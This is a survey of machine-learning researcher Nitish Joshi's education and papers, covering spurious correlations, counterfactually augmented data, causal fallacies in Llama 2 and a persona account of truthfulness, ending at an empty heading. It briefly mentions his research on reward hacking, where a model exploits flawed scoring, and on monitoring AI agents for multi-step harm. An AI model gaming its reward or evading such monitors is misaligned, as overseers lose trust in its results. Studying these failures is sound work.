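# Nitish Joshi: education, doctoral research at New York University, and main papers

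## Education, doctoral study and collaborators

Nitish Joshi is a machine-learning researcher who completed a doctoral thesis in computer science at New York University (NYU) in 2025 and had joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by October of that year. He works on language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions or classify passages. Most of his papers are about the concern that a model can get good scores for bad reasons. The early doctoral papers examine when a model relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, and whether the usual remedies help. A 2023 paper concerns how a model can tell true statements from false ones without being given labels. Some of his most recent work is on how to catch a model that earns its training reward by cheating.

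### Before the doctorate

On his home page in the first year of his doctorate, Joshi wrote that he had spent four years as an undergraduate at IIT Bombay, one of India's main engineering universities, majoring in computer science and engineering. For a few of those years he did research with Preethi Jyothi at the university's CSALT Lab. He also spent time at NEC Labs, a corporate research laboratory in Princeton, and at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill, where he worked with Mohit Bansal. The page gives no dates for either stay, but two papers from June 2019 help date the one at UNC, since one lists his address in Chapel Hill and the other in Bombay. He presented both papers that July in Florence at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference.

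The Chapel Hill paper, *Explore, Propose, and Assemble* (Jiang, Joshi and colleagues, 2019), concerned multi-hop questions, which can be answered only by connecting facts from several documents. Its system has three modules. The first selects relevant documents and arranges them in branching chains, the second proposes an answer for each chain, and the third combines a key sentence from every chain to produce a final answer. In the Bombay paper, *Cross-Lingual Training for Automatic Question Generation*, Kumar, Joshi and colleagues (2019) used the large supply of English examples to help train a model to write questions in Hindi and Chinese. They also released a new Hindi dataset of 6,555 sentences. Joshi then worked with Vinit Unni and Jyothi on speech recognition for accented speakers. Their paper, *Coupled Training Of Sequence-To-Sequence Models For Accented Speech Recognition*, appeared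 in 2020 at ICASSP, an IEEE conference on speech and signal processing. According to the paper, the problem is hard because an accent runs through a whole utterance in varying strength and is difficult to isolate.

Joshi shared first authorship on two of the three, with Yichen Jiang on the reading paper and with Unni on the speech paper. All three propose a better system for a difficult task, unlike the diagnostic studies of Joshi's doctorate. The reading paper is closest to Joshi's later work, because Jiang and colleagues tested whether their system had recovered the right chain of reasoning as well as whether its final answer was correct.

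### New York University

Joshi began a PhD at NYU's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences in August 2020, advised by He He, and joined the Machine Learning for Language group (ML2). On a home page from the first year, Joshi listed two interests, robust language understanding and models that need few resources. The interest in low-resource models continued the Hindi work but barely appears in the later papers. A short Underline profile from later in the doctorate, *Nitish Joshi*, mentions only robustness and out-of-distribution generalization.

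NYU's *Ph.D. Achievements* lists two fellowships for Joshi: a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for 2020 to 2023, and a Dean's Dissertation Fellowship from NYU's graduate school in 2023. The NSF award was announced in April 2020, some months before he started his doctorate.

His advisor, He He, is an Associate Professor of Computer Science and Data Science at NYU, according to her faculty page, *He He*. She earned her PhD at the University of Maryland, was a postdoc at Stanford and spent a year at Amazon Web Services working on dialogue systems. Her research now focuses on understanding large language models and making them more trustworthy. She is also a member of the CILVR Lab, the Alignment Research Group and ML2, according to her Underline profile, *He He*.

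NYU's Center for Data Science comes up in connection with Joshi's work because He He also holds an appointment there. Joshi's home page names only Courant, and his thesis is on the computer science department's list. The distinction between Courant and the Center means less now, because on November 13, 2025, NYU announced a new Courant Institute School that includes mathematics, computer science and the Center for Data Science (NYU, 2025). Joshi had moved to DeepMind by then.

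### Terms the papers share

Five terms recur throughout the doctoral work, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose someone wants a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and collects 1,000 of each from one website. Because of a quirk in the site's software, 900 of the negative reviews begin with an extra space, but only 100 of the positive ones do.

The usual way to build such a sorter is *finetuning*. The developer takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on the 2,000 labelled reviews. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and the small dataset then strongly influences what the model does.

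The extra space is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. A model that labeled reviews negative if they contained the extra space, and positive otherwise, would be right on 900 negative reviews and 900 positive ones, which is 90% accuracy. Ordinary training doesn't discourage relying on the space, because it rewards correct labels however the model arrives at them.

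Reviews from a second website whose software adds no spaces would be *out-of-distribution data*, test examples from a different source or pattern than the training examples. The space-counting model would find no added spaces and label every review positive, so its accuracy would drop to 50% on an even mix of positive and negative reviews. *Robustness* means keeping accuracy under such a change. A model that scored 85% on both sites would be more robust than the space-counting model, although it would look worse in a test on the first site alone. A study of robustness therefore needs at least two test sets, and its results depend heavily on how the researchers choose the second.

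Accuracy figures show that a model has failed, but not what information it picked up from the text. Researchers can look for that information with a *linear probe*. As a language model processes a review, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one such list, h, and learns a list of weights w, one for each number, and a constant b. It outputs yes if the weighted sum w·h + b is above zero. If a probe correctly predicts from the activations of unseen reviews whether each began with a space, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. This does not show whether the model uses the information to choose a label. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues used probes in this way to look for signs of truthfulness.

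### Collaborators

He He is a co-author on nearly everything Joshi published during the doctorate, and he came to work with most of his other regular co-authors through her group. His dblp page lists him as first author of four papers from these years: two in 2022 on accidental patterns in language data, and two in 2024, one on truthfulness and one on errors in causal reasoning. Others led the rest. One early example is QuALITY, a 2022 dataset for question answering over long texts. Richard Yuanzhe Pang, another of He He's doctoral students, was its first author, and Joshi was third of eleven.

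Abulhair Saparov was a postdoctoral researcher in the group until 2024 and then became an assistant professor at Purdue University. He and Joshi co-wrote four papers during Joshi's PhD. Joshi was first author on the truthfulness and causal reasoning papers, and Saparov led a 2023 study of deductive reasoning and a later one on how well transformers, the standard architecture for language models, learn to search. Pang and Vishakh Padmakumar, who had both worked on QuALITY, are also authors on both Saparov-led papers.

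Javier Rando came from ETH Zurich as a visiting student in 2023. He and Joshi contributed equally to the truthfulness paper, which dates from October of that year. Unlike Saparov, Rando appears only once in dblp's list of Joshi's work, so their collaboration seems to have been limited to the visit and that paper.

Najoung Kim, of Boston University, co-authored the truthfulness study and the two papers that Saparov led. Saparov and He He also worked on all three, so Kim probably came to work with Joshi through them, though this isn't stated in any of the papers.

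Rico Angell became a collaborator later. The first joint paper listed in ML Anthology's *Joshi, Nitish* is a 2025 workshop paper about monitoring AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, for harm that is visible only when the steps are viewed together. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) followed. One of them, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, gives Angell's address as NYU and names him and He He as equal advisors. Joshi's role had also changed. He shared first authorship of that paper with Xinpeng Wang of LMU Munich and was second author to Chen Yueh-Han on the monitoring papers.

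Joshi wrote a third ICLR 2026 paper, on the biases of models that score answers according to human preferences, with Anirudh Bharadwaj, Chaitanya Malaviya and Mark Yatskar. Unlike most of his recent publications, it has neither He He nor Angell as an author.

### Thesis and move to Google DeepMind

NYU's *Theses & Reports* lists the dissertation, *Understanding and Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization in Language Models*, under 2025, without a month. In the abstract, Joshi uses "goal misgeneralization" for a model that does well on data like its training data but fails systematically on other data because it has learned an unintended function. He distinguishes this from random performance and from lacking the ability to do the task. The distinction matters in the film-review example, where the space-counter scores 50% on the second website, as random guessing would. Its errors follow a pattern,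 because it calls every negative review positive, which anyone who knew about the spaces could have predicted.

Joshi deliberately uses the term broadly enough to include a review sorter, which has no goal in the everyday sense. He wants a single heading for problems that researchers had studied separately: spurious correlations, underspecification (training data that fit several different rules equally well), and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn a high reward without doing the task.

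Most of the thesis draws on published papers. The first part presents a method for reducing a model's reliance on spurious correlations when nobody knows in advance which ones it has learned. Aahlad Puli led that work, and Joshi contributed. Joshi then examines why a popular remedy, adding minimally edited copies of training examples, brings little or no benefit in practice. He next argues that spurious correlations in language are of two kinds. Some features, such as extra spaces, are irrelevant to the label, while others, such as negation, matter but have an effect that depends on the rest of the sentence. A remedy suited to the first kind may work badly on the second. The last part moves from finetuning to faulty causal reasoning that models learn from their original training text, and to which features a model tends to use when the examples in its prompt are consistent with more than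 one.

The thesis abstract does not mention the truthfulness paper, although Joshi was its first author. That paper is about how a model acquires a useful ability, which fits poorly in a thesis about failures.

The thesis lists reward hacking and the safety of agents built on language models as future directions, and Joshi's papers with Angell address both. The reward hacking paper, from October 2025, still gives Joshi an NYU address, with the footnote "Now at Google DeepMind." The footnote doesn't include a job title or start date, and his exact role there is undocumented.

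## Studies of spurious correlations and causal shortcuts

Most of the experiments in Joshi's early work on spurious correlations use natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers write many of the hypotheses, and their habits leave patterns in the data. For example, they often produce a contradiction by negating the premise, so a model can score well by predicting "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not".

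### Edits that flip the label

Counterfactually augmented data was meant to break such patterns. Workers change as few words as possible in an existing example so that its correct label flips, and the developer trains a model on both versions. The words that the two versions share occur equally often with each label, so they no longer predict it. Only the changed words do, and those should be the real reasons for the label. In practice, the method often worked less well than hoped. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reported no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary data, and found that the edited examples could make models less robust on difficult tests.

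Joshi and He argued in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021; presented at ACL 2022) that the edits also hide evidence the model needs. In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", which changes the label to contradiction. The word "two" now appears once with each label, so it looks as useless as the extra space in the film-review example. A simple word-counting classifier trained on this pair would give every word except the two verbs a weight of zero, so it would miss the contradiction if someone changed "two" to "three".

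A small linear model makes the argument exact. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features x_r, drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ_r, and spurious features x_s, with mean yμ_s. Only the link between x_s and y can change at test time. Least-squares training gives weight to both sets of features because both predict y. An ideal edit moves an example to the other class by shifting x_r by −2yμ_r and leaving x_s unchanged. When the original and edited examples are combined, x_s has no correlation with the label, so its weight drops to zero, as intended.

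Now suppose there are two groups of robust features, x_r1 and x_r2, and the workers edit only x_r1. Then x_r2 also loses its correlation with the label, and the model gives it no weight. If the workers edit only a small part of the robust signal, the model has a larger test error than one trained on no edits. To find the cutoff, let all variances be 1 and let μ_r and μ_s have length 1, so that a = ‖μ_r1‖² is the edited share. Joshi and He state that the edits increase test error if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. Solving the model from the definitions in their main text gives a cutoff of 1/2 instead, because the test error is (1 − a)/(2 + 2a) with the edits and 1/6 without.

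To look for the same effect in real data, they used rules to sort crowdworkers' edits into six types and finetuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on one type at a time. Each NLI training set had 1,400 examples, half originals and half edits. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 ordinary examples from SNLI, the dataset the workers had edited. The table gives accuracy on test sets that each contain one type of edit.

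| Training data | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions helped with insertions but left the model 14 points below the baseline on negations. Phrase replacements transferred better, probably because the category includes many of the others. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where training on word replacements also raised accuracy on insertions from 57.1% to 66.8%.

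The variety of edits mattered more than the number of examples. With that number fixed, adding more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, an NLI dataset with text from more genres. Edited data outperformed ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. It raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI slightly, from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered that of RoBERTa, a stronger model, from 73.8% to 70.0%. The workers' edits also strengthened one of the patterns they were meant to remove, by making negated hypotheses even more likely to be contradictions. On MNLI examples where a negated hypothesis was not a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

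The six types only roughly represent the reasons behind a label, and the training sets were small. But the diagnosis suggests making the edits more varied, and Joshi and He proposed having a generative model write them. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) supported this idea, as its looser, machine-written edits outperformed crowdworkers' minimal ones on most out-of-distribution sentiment tests. Language models can now produce such edits from a simple prompt, as in *SALAD* (2025), but results are mixed. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), machine-written edits generally improved robustness on SIB200, a multilingual topic classification task, but consistently reduced it on English NLI, the task where Joshi and He had found the problem.

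### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Calling the word "not" spurious is awkward, because nobody can understand a sentence while ignoring it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two ideas from the theory of causation to separate such words from truly irrelevant ones. Joshi and Xiang Pan were equal first authors. For a feature x and a label y, with the rest of the text held fixed, the definitions are:

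- *Probability of necessity*: given an example that has feature x and label y, the probability that the label changes if something else replaces x.
- *Probability of sufficiency*: given an example that has neither x nor y, the probability that putting x in produces label y.

Averaging over many texts gives a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency for each feature and label. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They concede that this definition is strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word. It is more useful to distinguish spurious features by how necessary they are.

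A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because swapping it for another name doesn't change the sentiment. Negation in NLI is necessary but not sufficient. If a premise describes a sum that grows over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, and a reader who can't see the "not" can't tell whether it does. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis does not reliably create a contradiction. Word overlap between the two sentences is also necessary but not sufficient. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis breaks the entailment, but two sentences can share every word and still mean different things.

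The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features complicates testing. To check whether a model ignores an irrelevant feature, a researcher can change it and see whether the answer stays the same. Changing a necessary feature should often change the answer, so the researcher has to keep the feature and alter the text around it, which introduces new difficulties. HANS, a well-known test set for reliance on word overlap, uses constructions such as the passive that are rare in MNLI. RoBERTa-large, finetuned on MNLI, correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailment examples in HANS, but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailment examples in MNLI itself. Some of the failure on HANS may therefore reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on word overlap.

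The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features also matters for methods that remove a feature from a model's activations. Joshi and colleagues tested iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear probe to detect the feature, deletes the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeats with a new probe. They added "!!" to some hypotheses, mostly neutral ones, as an irrelevant feature, and used word overlap as a necessary one. Removing the punctuation feature hardly affected accuracy on the natural language inference (NLI) task. With word overlap, task accuracy fell sharply at around 300 rounds, just as the probes stopped finding the feature. The model had combined overlap with other information to reach its answers, and the deletion destroyed that combination.

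This also helps explain a puzzling earlier result, in which training meant to reduce a bias made the biased feature easier to find in the activations. Joshi and colleagues reproduced the contrast in a synthetic task. When a symbol was irrelevant to the label, it became harder to detect as its correlation with the label weakened, but when its presence reversed the label, it stayed easy to detect whatever the correlation. The results on real text were less consistent. Balancing the data lowered a score for how easily a probe could read the punctuation from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for overlap barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. But two other debiasing methods left the punctuation score at 42.9 and 48.5.

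The removal experiment compares an artificial mark with a complicated property of two sentences, which differ in more than necessity. Another problem is that linear probes often reach high accuracy by relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the intended one, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) found. Deleting what a probe has found may therefore delete other features, which could account for part of the damage in the overlap experiment. A survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), describes the same difficulty for methods that adjust a concept in a model's activations instead of deleting it.

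Estimating necessity and sufficiency is laborious because people have to relabel the altered examples, and the definitions don't supply a training method for necessary features. Some later work doesn't use the distinction. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) treats a feature as spurious only if it has no causal relation to the object in a picture, such as the scenery behind a bird. This is reasonable for pictures, where the background can usually be removed without loss, but it would not cover the word "not" in a sentence.

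### Two papers Joshi joined

Aahlad Puli led a project on handling irrelevant features that nobody has listed. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that labelled data from one source isn't enough to do this. For any learning algorithm, there are cases where a robust model would reach 90% accuracy everywhere but the algorithm does no better than chance somewhere. Their method therefore also uses knowledge of where the meaning lies in order to corrupt it. Shuffling small patches of a bird photograph breaks up the bird's shape but keeps traces of the background. A model trained on the shuffled photographs has to rely mostly on the background, and they use its predictions to decide which examples should count for less when training the final model. On photographs where the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds was reversed at test time, this raised accuracy from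 68.0% to 86.9%, close to the 87.2% of a method that had background labels. Masking the centre of chest X-rays raised accuracy at detecting enlarged hearts from 65.3% to 78.7%. On NLI, shuffling words raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 67.9% to 74.3%, but average accuracy dropped from 82.4% to 79.7%. The approach can fail if the corruption also removes the irrelevant feature or leaves too much of the meaning intact. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still describes reliance on spurious features as common across benchmarks.

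The other paper, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), is about prompts. Chenglei Si and Dan Friedman were its equal first authors, and Joshi was third. Si, Friedman and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well, such as positive film reviews against negative restaurant reviews. They then tested the models on cases where the rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to topic. On NLI, the basic version, davinci, tended towards shallow features, while text-davinci-002, which had extra training to follow instructions, tended towards entailment. Hints in the prompt helped unevenly. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with descriptive words raised text-davinci-002's use of genre, when that was the intended rule, from 28.7% to 95.5%, but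 its use of word overlap fell from 39.2% to 36.0%. Those models are long out of date, but ambiguity still lowers accuracy in newer ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters and found that examples that made the task clear worked better than ambiguous ones, by a margin that generally grew with more examples. On simple tasks, though, a few clear examples can be enough. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2 2B kept 95% accuracy when seven of its ten examples were ambiguous.

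### Order of mention and causal claims

The third paper Joshi led, *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), tests whether a language model can infer causal relations that its training text doesn't state. GPT-4 had done well on tests of causal reasoning, but it might have been recalling statements such as "smoking causes cancer" from its training text. Joshi and his colleagues therefore invented 100 events, named event1 to event100, and generated a graph of which events caused which. A program then generated sentences about when and where the events happened and what would have happened without them. In the main experiments, these sentences never stated a cause. Each dataset had 40,000 short passages, 36,000 of them for finetuning. The experiments used Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, mostly the version with 7 billion parameters.

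For each pair of events, the main test compares the probabilities the finetuned model gives to three claims: X causes Y, Y causes X, and there is no causal relation. The most probable claim counts as the model's answer, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The first finding is that the model learned which name came first in a sentence and nothing about time or cause. In one dataset, every sentence named the earlier event first, as in "event5 happened before event3". On pairs where X was a cause of Y, the model chose the correct claim 92.59% of the time when the test worded it as "X can cause Y", but only 1.85% of the time when the test worded it as "Y can be caused by X". In a second dataset, every sentence named the later event first, as in "Y followed X", and the scores were 0% and 100%, respectively. Versions with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters showed the same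 effect. Putting even 10% of the sentences in the opposite order greatly weakened it.

Models may learn this shortcut from ordinary text. Llama 2's training data isn't available, so Joshi and colleagues checked the order in which 40 familiar causal pairs appear in the Pile, a large public collection of text. When cause and effect appeared close together, the cause came first 60.77% of the time, though this doesn't show that the ordering caused the models to learn the shortcut.

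With the order of mention randomized, the 7-billion-parameter model could draw some sound conclusions.

| What the finetuning text says | Conclusion tested | Model's accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither directly caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 28.70% | 33.3% |
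| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The model did no better than guessing on the counterfactual tests (the last two rows), even though to people "Y would not have happened without X" means nearly the same as "X caused Y". The larger versions improved on the fourth row but not on the third. The poor results may be partly due to the wording, since the program phrased counterfactuals as stilted questions with one-word answers. One example is whether event84 would still happen without event33, given that event84 has no other causes, and the answer is "yes".

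Randomizing the order also exposed a second error, the *post hoc* fallacy, which is to conclude that X caused Y because X came first. All three sizes of Llama 2 made this error more often than chance, and the larger ones made it more. When the 7-billion-parameter model had only two options, that X causes Y or that it doesn't, it chose the causal claim 71.29% of the time. Adding explicit statements about some causes to the finetuning text made the model more likely to answer that other pairs had no causal relation. Those pairs were causal in the hidden graph, so the change made an unjustified inference less common without making the model better at finding causes.

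Joshi and colleagues imagined a model learning new causes from text such as medical journals, but they finetuned a single model family on template sentences about numbered events. Later studies have found order effects in more natural text and in other models, although they put the text in the prompt instead of finetuning on it. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reported that models do well when a story tells events in causal order, and that asking them to write out the causal graph first makes their answers more reliable. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and found that naming the effect before the cause significantly lowered the performance of some of them. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025),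 which cites the 2024 paper for the idea, found that rewording a question from "does X cause Y" to "is Y caused by X" also changed models' answers.

Evidence from the newest models is less direct. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to work out the timelines of 360 narratives. The models failed most on flashbacks, where both the story and the list of events they were given put the later event first. This is consistent with models relying on order of mention, but the study tested temporal reasoning, not causal reasoning, so it can't show whether current models still make the causal error that Joshi and colleagues found in Llama 2.

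## The persona hypothesis about truthfulness

By 2023, researchers had found that they could often tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi's 2023 paper with Javier Rando, which appeared in final form in 2024 at the language processing conference EMNLP, proposes an explanation. The finding needs explaining because models learn from text that mixes facts with falsehoods, usually without labels, and a model that only imitates this text should repeat whichever claim is more common. Joshi and colleagues use vaccines as their example. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, while the website InfoWars claimed that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer.

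### Agents and personas

Joshi and colleagues call a source of text, such as the BBC or InfoWars, an *agent*. Each agent has its own beliefs and style. A *persona* is a group of agents whose text has features in common. Formally, they model text generation as drawing an agent θ from a persona λ's probability distribution p(θ | λ), then drawing a piece of text x from that agent's distribution p(x | θ).

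No agent is right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true by copying one reliable agent. But reliable agents may resemble each other, for example by writing formally or agreeing on certain facts, and a model that groups them can predict text better. Suppose half the agents write true statements 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. An unknown agent's first statement has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the agent has a 90% chance of belonging to the reliable half, and its next statement has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% chance of being true, even on an unrelated subject.

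The hypothesis has two parts:

1. A model infers from the context whether the text comes from a truthful or an untruthful persona, represents this in its activations, and writes text to match.
2. It can do this only if the truthful agents in its training data really do have features in common.

Joshi and colleagues call a statement truthful if it is consistent with what most experts in the field agree on, and untruthful if it is a plausible falsehood that already circulates online. Their hypothesis excludes hallucinations, which are falsehoods, such as an invented court case or citation, that have no support in the model's training text.

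### Probing and finetuning Alpaca

They tested the first part on Alpaca, a Llama model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark for "imitative falsehoods", which are common human misconceptions that a model repeats, such as that blood type affects personality. According to *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), larger models sometimes did worse on it because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

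If a model infers a persona from the question, its activations before it starts to write should indicate whether its answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues recorded Alpaca's activations on each question, let it answer, and used an automatic grader, GPT-judge, to label the answer. They trained linear probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half, over 20 random splits. The best probe, at layer 17, achieved an F1 score of about 65%, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

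Probes given only the instruction, which was the same for every question, did no better than chance. Performance rose as the probes were given more of the question, and adding the finished answer helped little. Topic alone can't explain the results, because the probes beat chance within five of the six largest categories. But they did much better on economics than on stereotypes, and Joshi and colleagues suggest this could mean there are several smaller truthful groups.

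The second experiment tested whether a persona controls what the model writes. The researchers finetuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The facts in the training questions don't help with the test questions, so any improvement should come from something more general. They also finetuned a version on false answers. As controls, they used quiz questions from TriviaQA and search queries from MS MARCO, because these questions lack popular false answers. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The researchers served as the human judges.

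| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% (31.6 to 46.4) | 31.7% (24.6 to 38.8) | 54.2% (43.5 to 64.9) |
| True answers | 74.4% (67.8 to 81.0) | 58.0% (50.5 to 65.5) | 59.4% (48.9 to 69.9) |
| False answers | 9.8% (5.3 to 14.3) | 6.7% (2.9 to 10.5) | 30.7% (20.8 to 40.6) |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% (17.9 to 30.9) | 15.2% (9.8 to 20.6) | 45.3% (34.6 to 56.0) |
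| MS MARCO | 37.8% (30.4 to 45.2) | 21.3% (15.1 to 27.5) | 49.2% (38.5 to 59.9) |

The effect on TruthfulQA is large in both directions. Finetuning on true answers raised truthfulness by 26 points by human judgement and 35 by the automatic judge. Neither control helped, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. Truthfulness also improved on whole categories that Joshi and colleagues left out of the training data. Finetuning on 20% of the questions worked as well as finetuning on 80%, as expected if the model already had a truthful persona and finetuning only had to steer the model towards it.

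The results are weaker on BigBench misconceptions, a set of 83 questions from a different benchmark. Finetuning on true answers raised truthfulness from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is well within the margin of error. Finetuning on false answers clearly lowered it, since the top of the finetuned model's interval (40.6%) is below the bottom of the original model's (43.5%). Outside TruthfulQA, there is therefore good evidence only that finetuning can make a model less truthful.

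### An arithmetic world with seven agents

Joshi and colleagues couldn't change Llama's training text, so they tested the second part on small transformers trained from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each operator has a true reading and a false one. In their example, the true reading of op is addition, so op(3, 2) is 5, and the false reading is subtraction, which gives 1. Every line of training text includes the name of its agent, as in "A | 3 op 2 = 5". A truthful agent uses the true reading more than 80% of the time and an untruthful agent less than 20%, so the training text contains both answers to the same problem.

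The actual operators were more unusual, so that the true and false readings would be about equally hard to learn. For one operator, the true reading adds the first digit of x + 4 to the first digit of y + y. When x is 30 and y is 20, the true reading gives 7 and the false reading gives 30.

The main test had four operators and seven agents. The table shows which reading each agent usually follows. Only agents A, B and C differ between the two versions of the training data.

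| Agent | op1 | op2 | op3 | op4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, with a truthful persona | true | true | true | true |
| C, with a truthful persona | false | false | false | false |
| A, without one | true | true | false | false |
| B, without one | false | false | true | true |
| C, without one | false | true | false | true |
| D | false | false | false | not shown |
| E | false | false | true | not shown |
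| F | false | true | true | not shown |
| G | true | true | true | not shown |

The training data never shows D, E, F or G using op4, so the model has to extrapolate from the other three operators. When the data contains a truthful persona, G behaves like A and B, who are also truthful on op4, and the model predicts the true answer for G. D behaves like C, and the model predicts the false answer for D. Results for E and F, which match neither group, varied much more between runs.

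Without a truthful persona, G has no exact match. Its closest match is A, which agrees with it on two operators, while B and C each agree with it on one. A follows the false reading of op4, so the model should give a false answer for G, the most truthful of the new agents. By the same count, D, the least truthful, is closest to B and C, which are both truthful on op4, so it should get a true answer. Joshi and colleagues found no consistent trend across the four agents in this version.

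They also trained probes in a simpler setting with four agents and 8 to 20 operators. The probes predicted truthfulness better when two of the agents were truthful on every operator than when each agent was truthful on a different set.

Nothing in the training text marks either reading as true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the table would leave the text unchanged but turn the truthful persona into an untruthful one. The experiment shows that a model can learn which agents tend to agree and extend the pattern to new cases. The hypothesis requires only this ability from the model, but it also requires that reliable sources in real text have more in common with each other than with unreliable ones.

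Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model computes one answer or both. They trained probes on its activations just before the digit where the two answers differ. For agent G, the probes recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79.33% of the time. For agent D, they recovered the true answer 92.66% of the time and the false one 96.38%. Control probes for unrelated operators scored between 24% and 48%. The model seems to compute both answers and then choose one according to the agent. If Alpaca does the same, finetuning would only have to change which answer the model chooses, which could explain why a few examples were enough. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) similarly reported that the activations of full-sized language models contained both the correct answer and the answer the model went on to give, including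 on TruthfulQA, and that the two often differed.

### Other explanations

The Alpaca probe may have detected confidence instead of a persona. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained probes on six models to predict from the question alone whether the answer would be correct. Probes trained on TriviaQA also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but not on mathematical word problems. When a model answered "I don't know", its probe score tended to be low. Joshi and colleagues chose TriviaQA as a control because its questions were unlikely to evoke a truthful or untruthful persona. If question-only probes work on TriviaQA too, their success on TruthfulQA isn't strong evidence of a persona.

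They also argued that the activations they probed contain no information about the answer, so the probe must have detected the question's style or a false assumption in it. But a model generates the first word of its answer from the activations at the end of the prompt, so these could well contain information about the answer.

In a footnote, Joshi and colleagues raise a simpler possible explanation for the finetuning result. Many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, and "no" is often the right answer, so a model could score much higher by learning to reject the premise. They added the BigBench test to rule out such shortcuts, but truthful finetuning improved scores on it only slightly, which leaves the possibility open. The gains on held-out categories don't rule it out either, because those questions come from the same benchmark and can share the pattern.

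Even if a truthful persona exists, nobody knows which features define it. Joshi and colleagues say their experiments show only that some usable features exist, and that these may be spurious. Political slant is one candidate. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on truthfulness datasets to score answers tended to develop a left-leaning bias. A model that used such a feature to recognise reliable sources would make mistakes when inaccurate sources had the feature or accurate ones lacked it.

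Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the arithmetic setting is also easier than real text. Each line names its agent, whereas a model trained on real text has to infer the source from the writing. The true and false readings are equally hard to compute, and the truthful agents agree on nearly everything. They also concede that their definition of a persona is broad enough to include rival accounts, such as a model learning from the verdicts of fact-checking websites. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

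### Later tests

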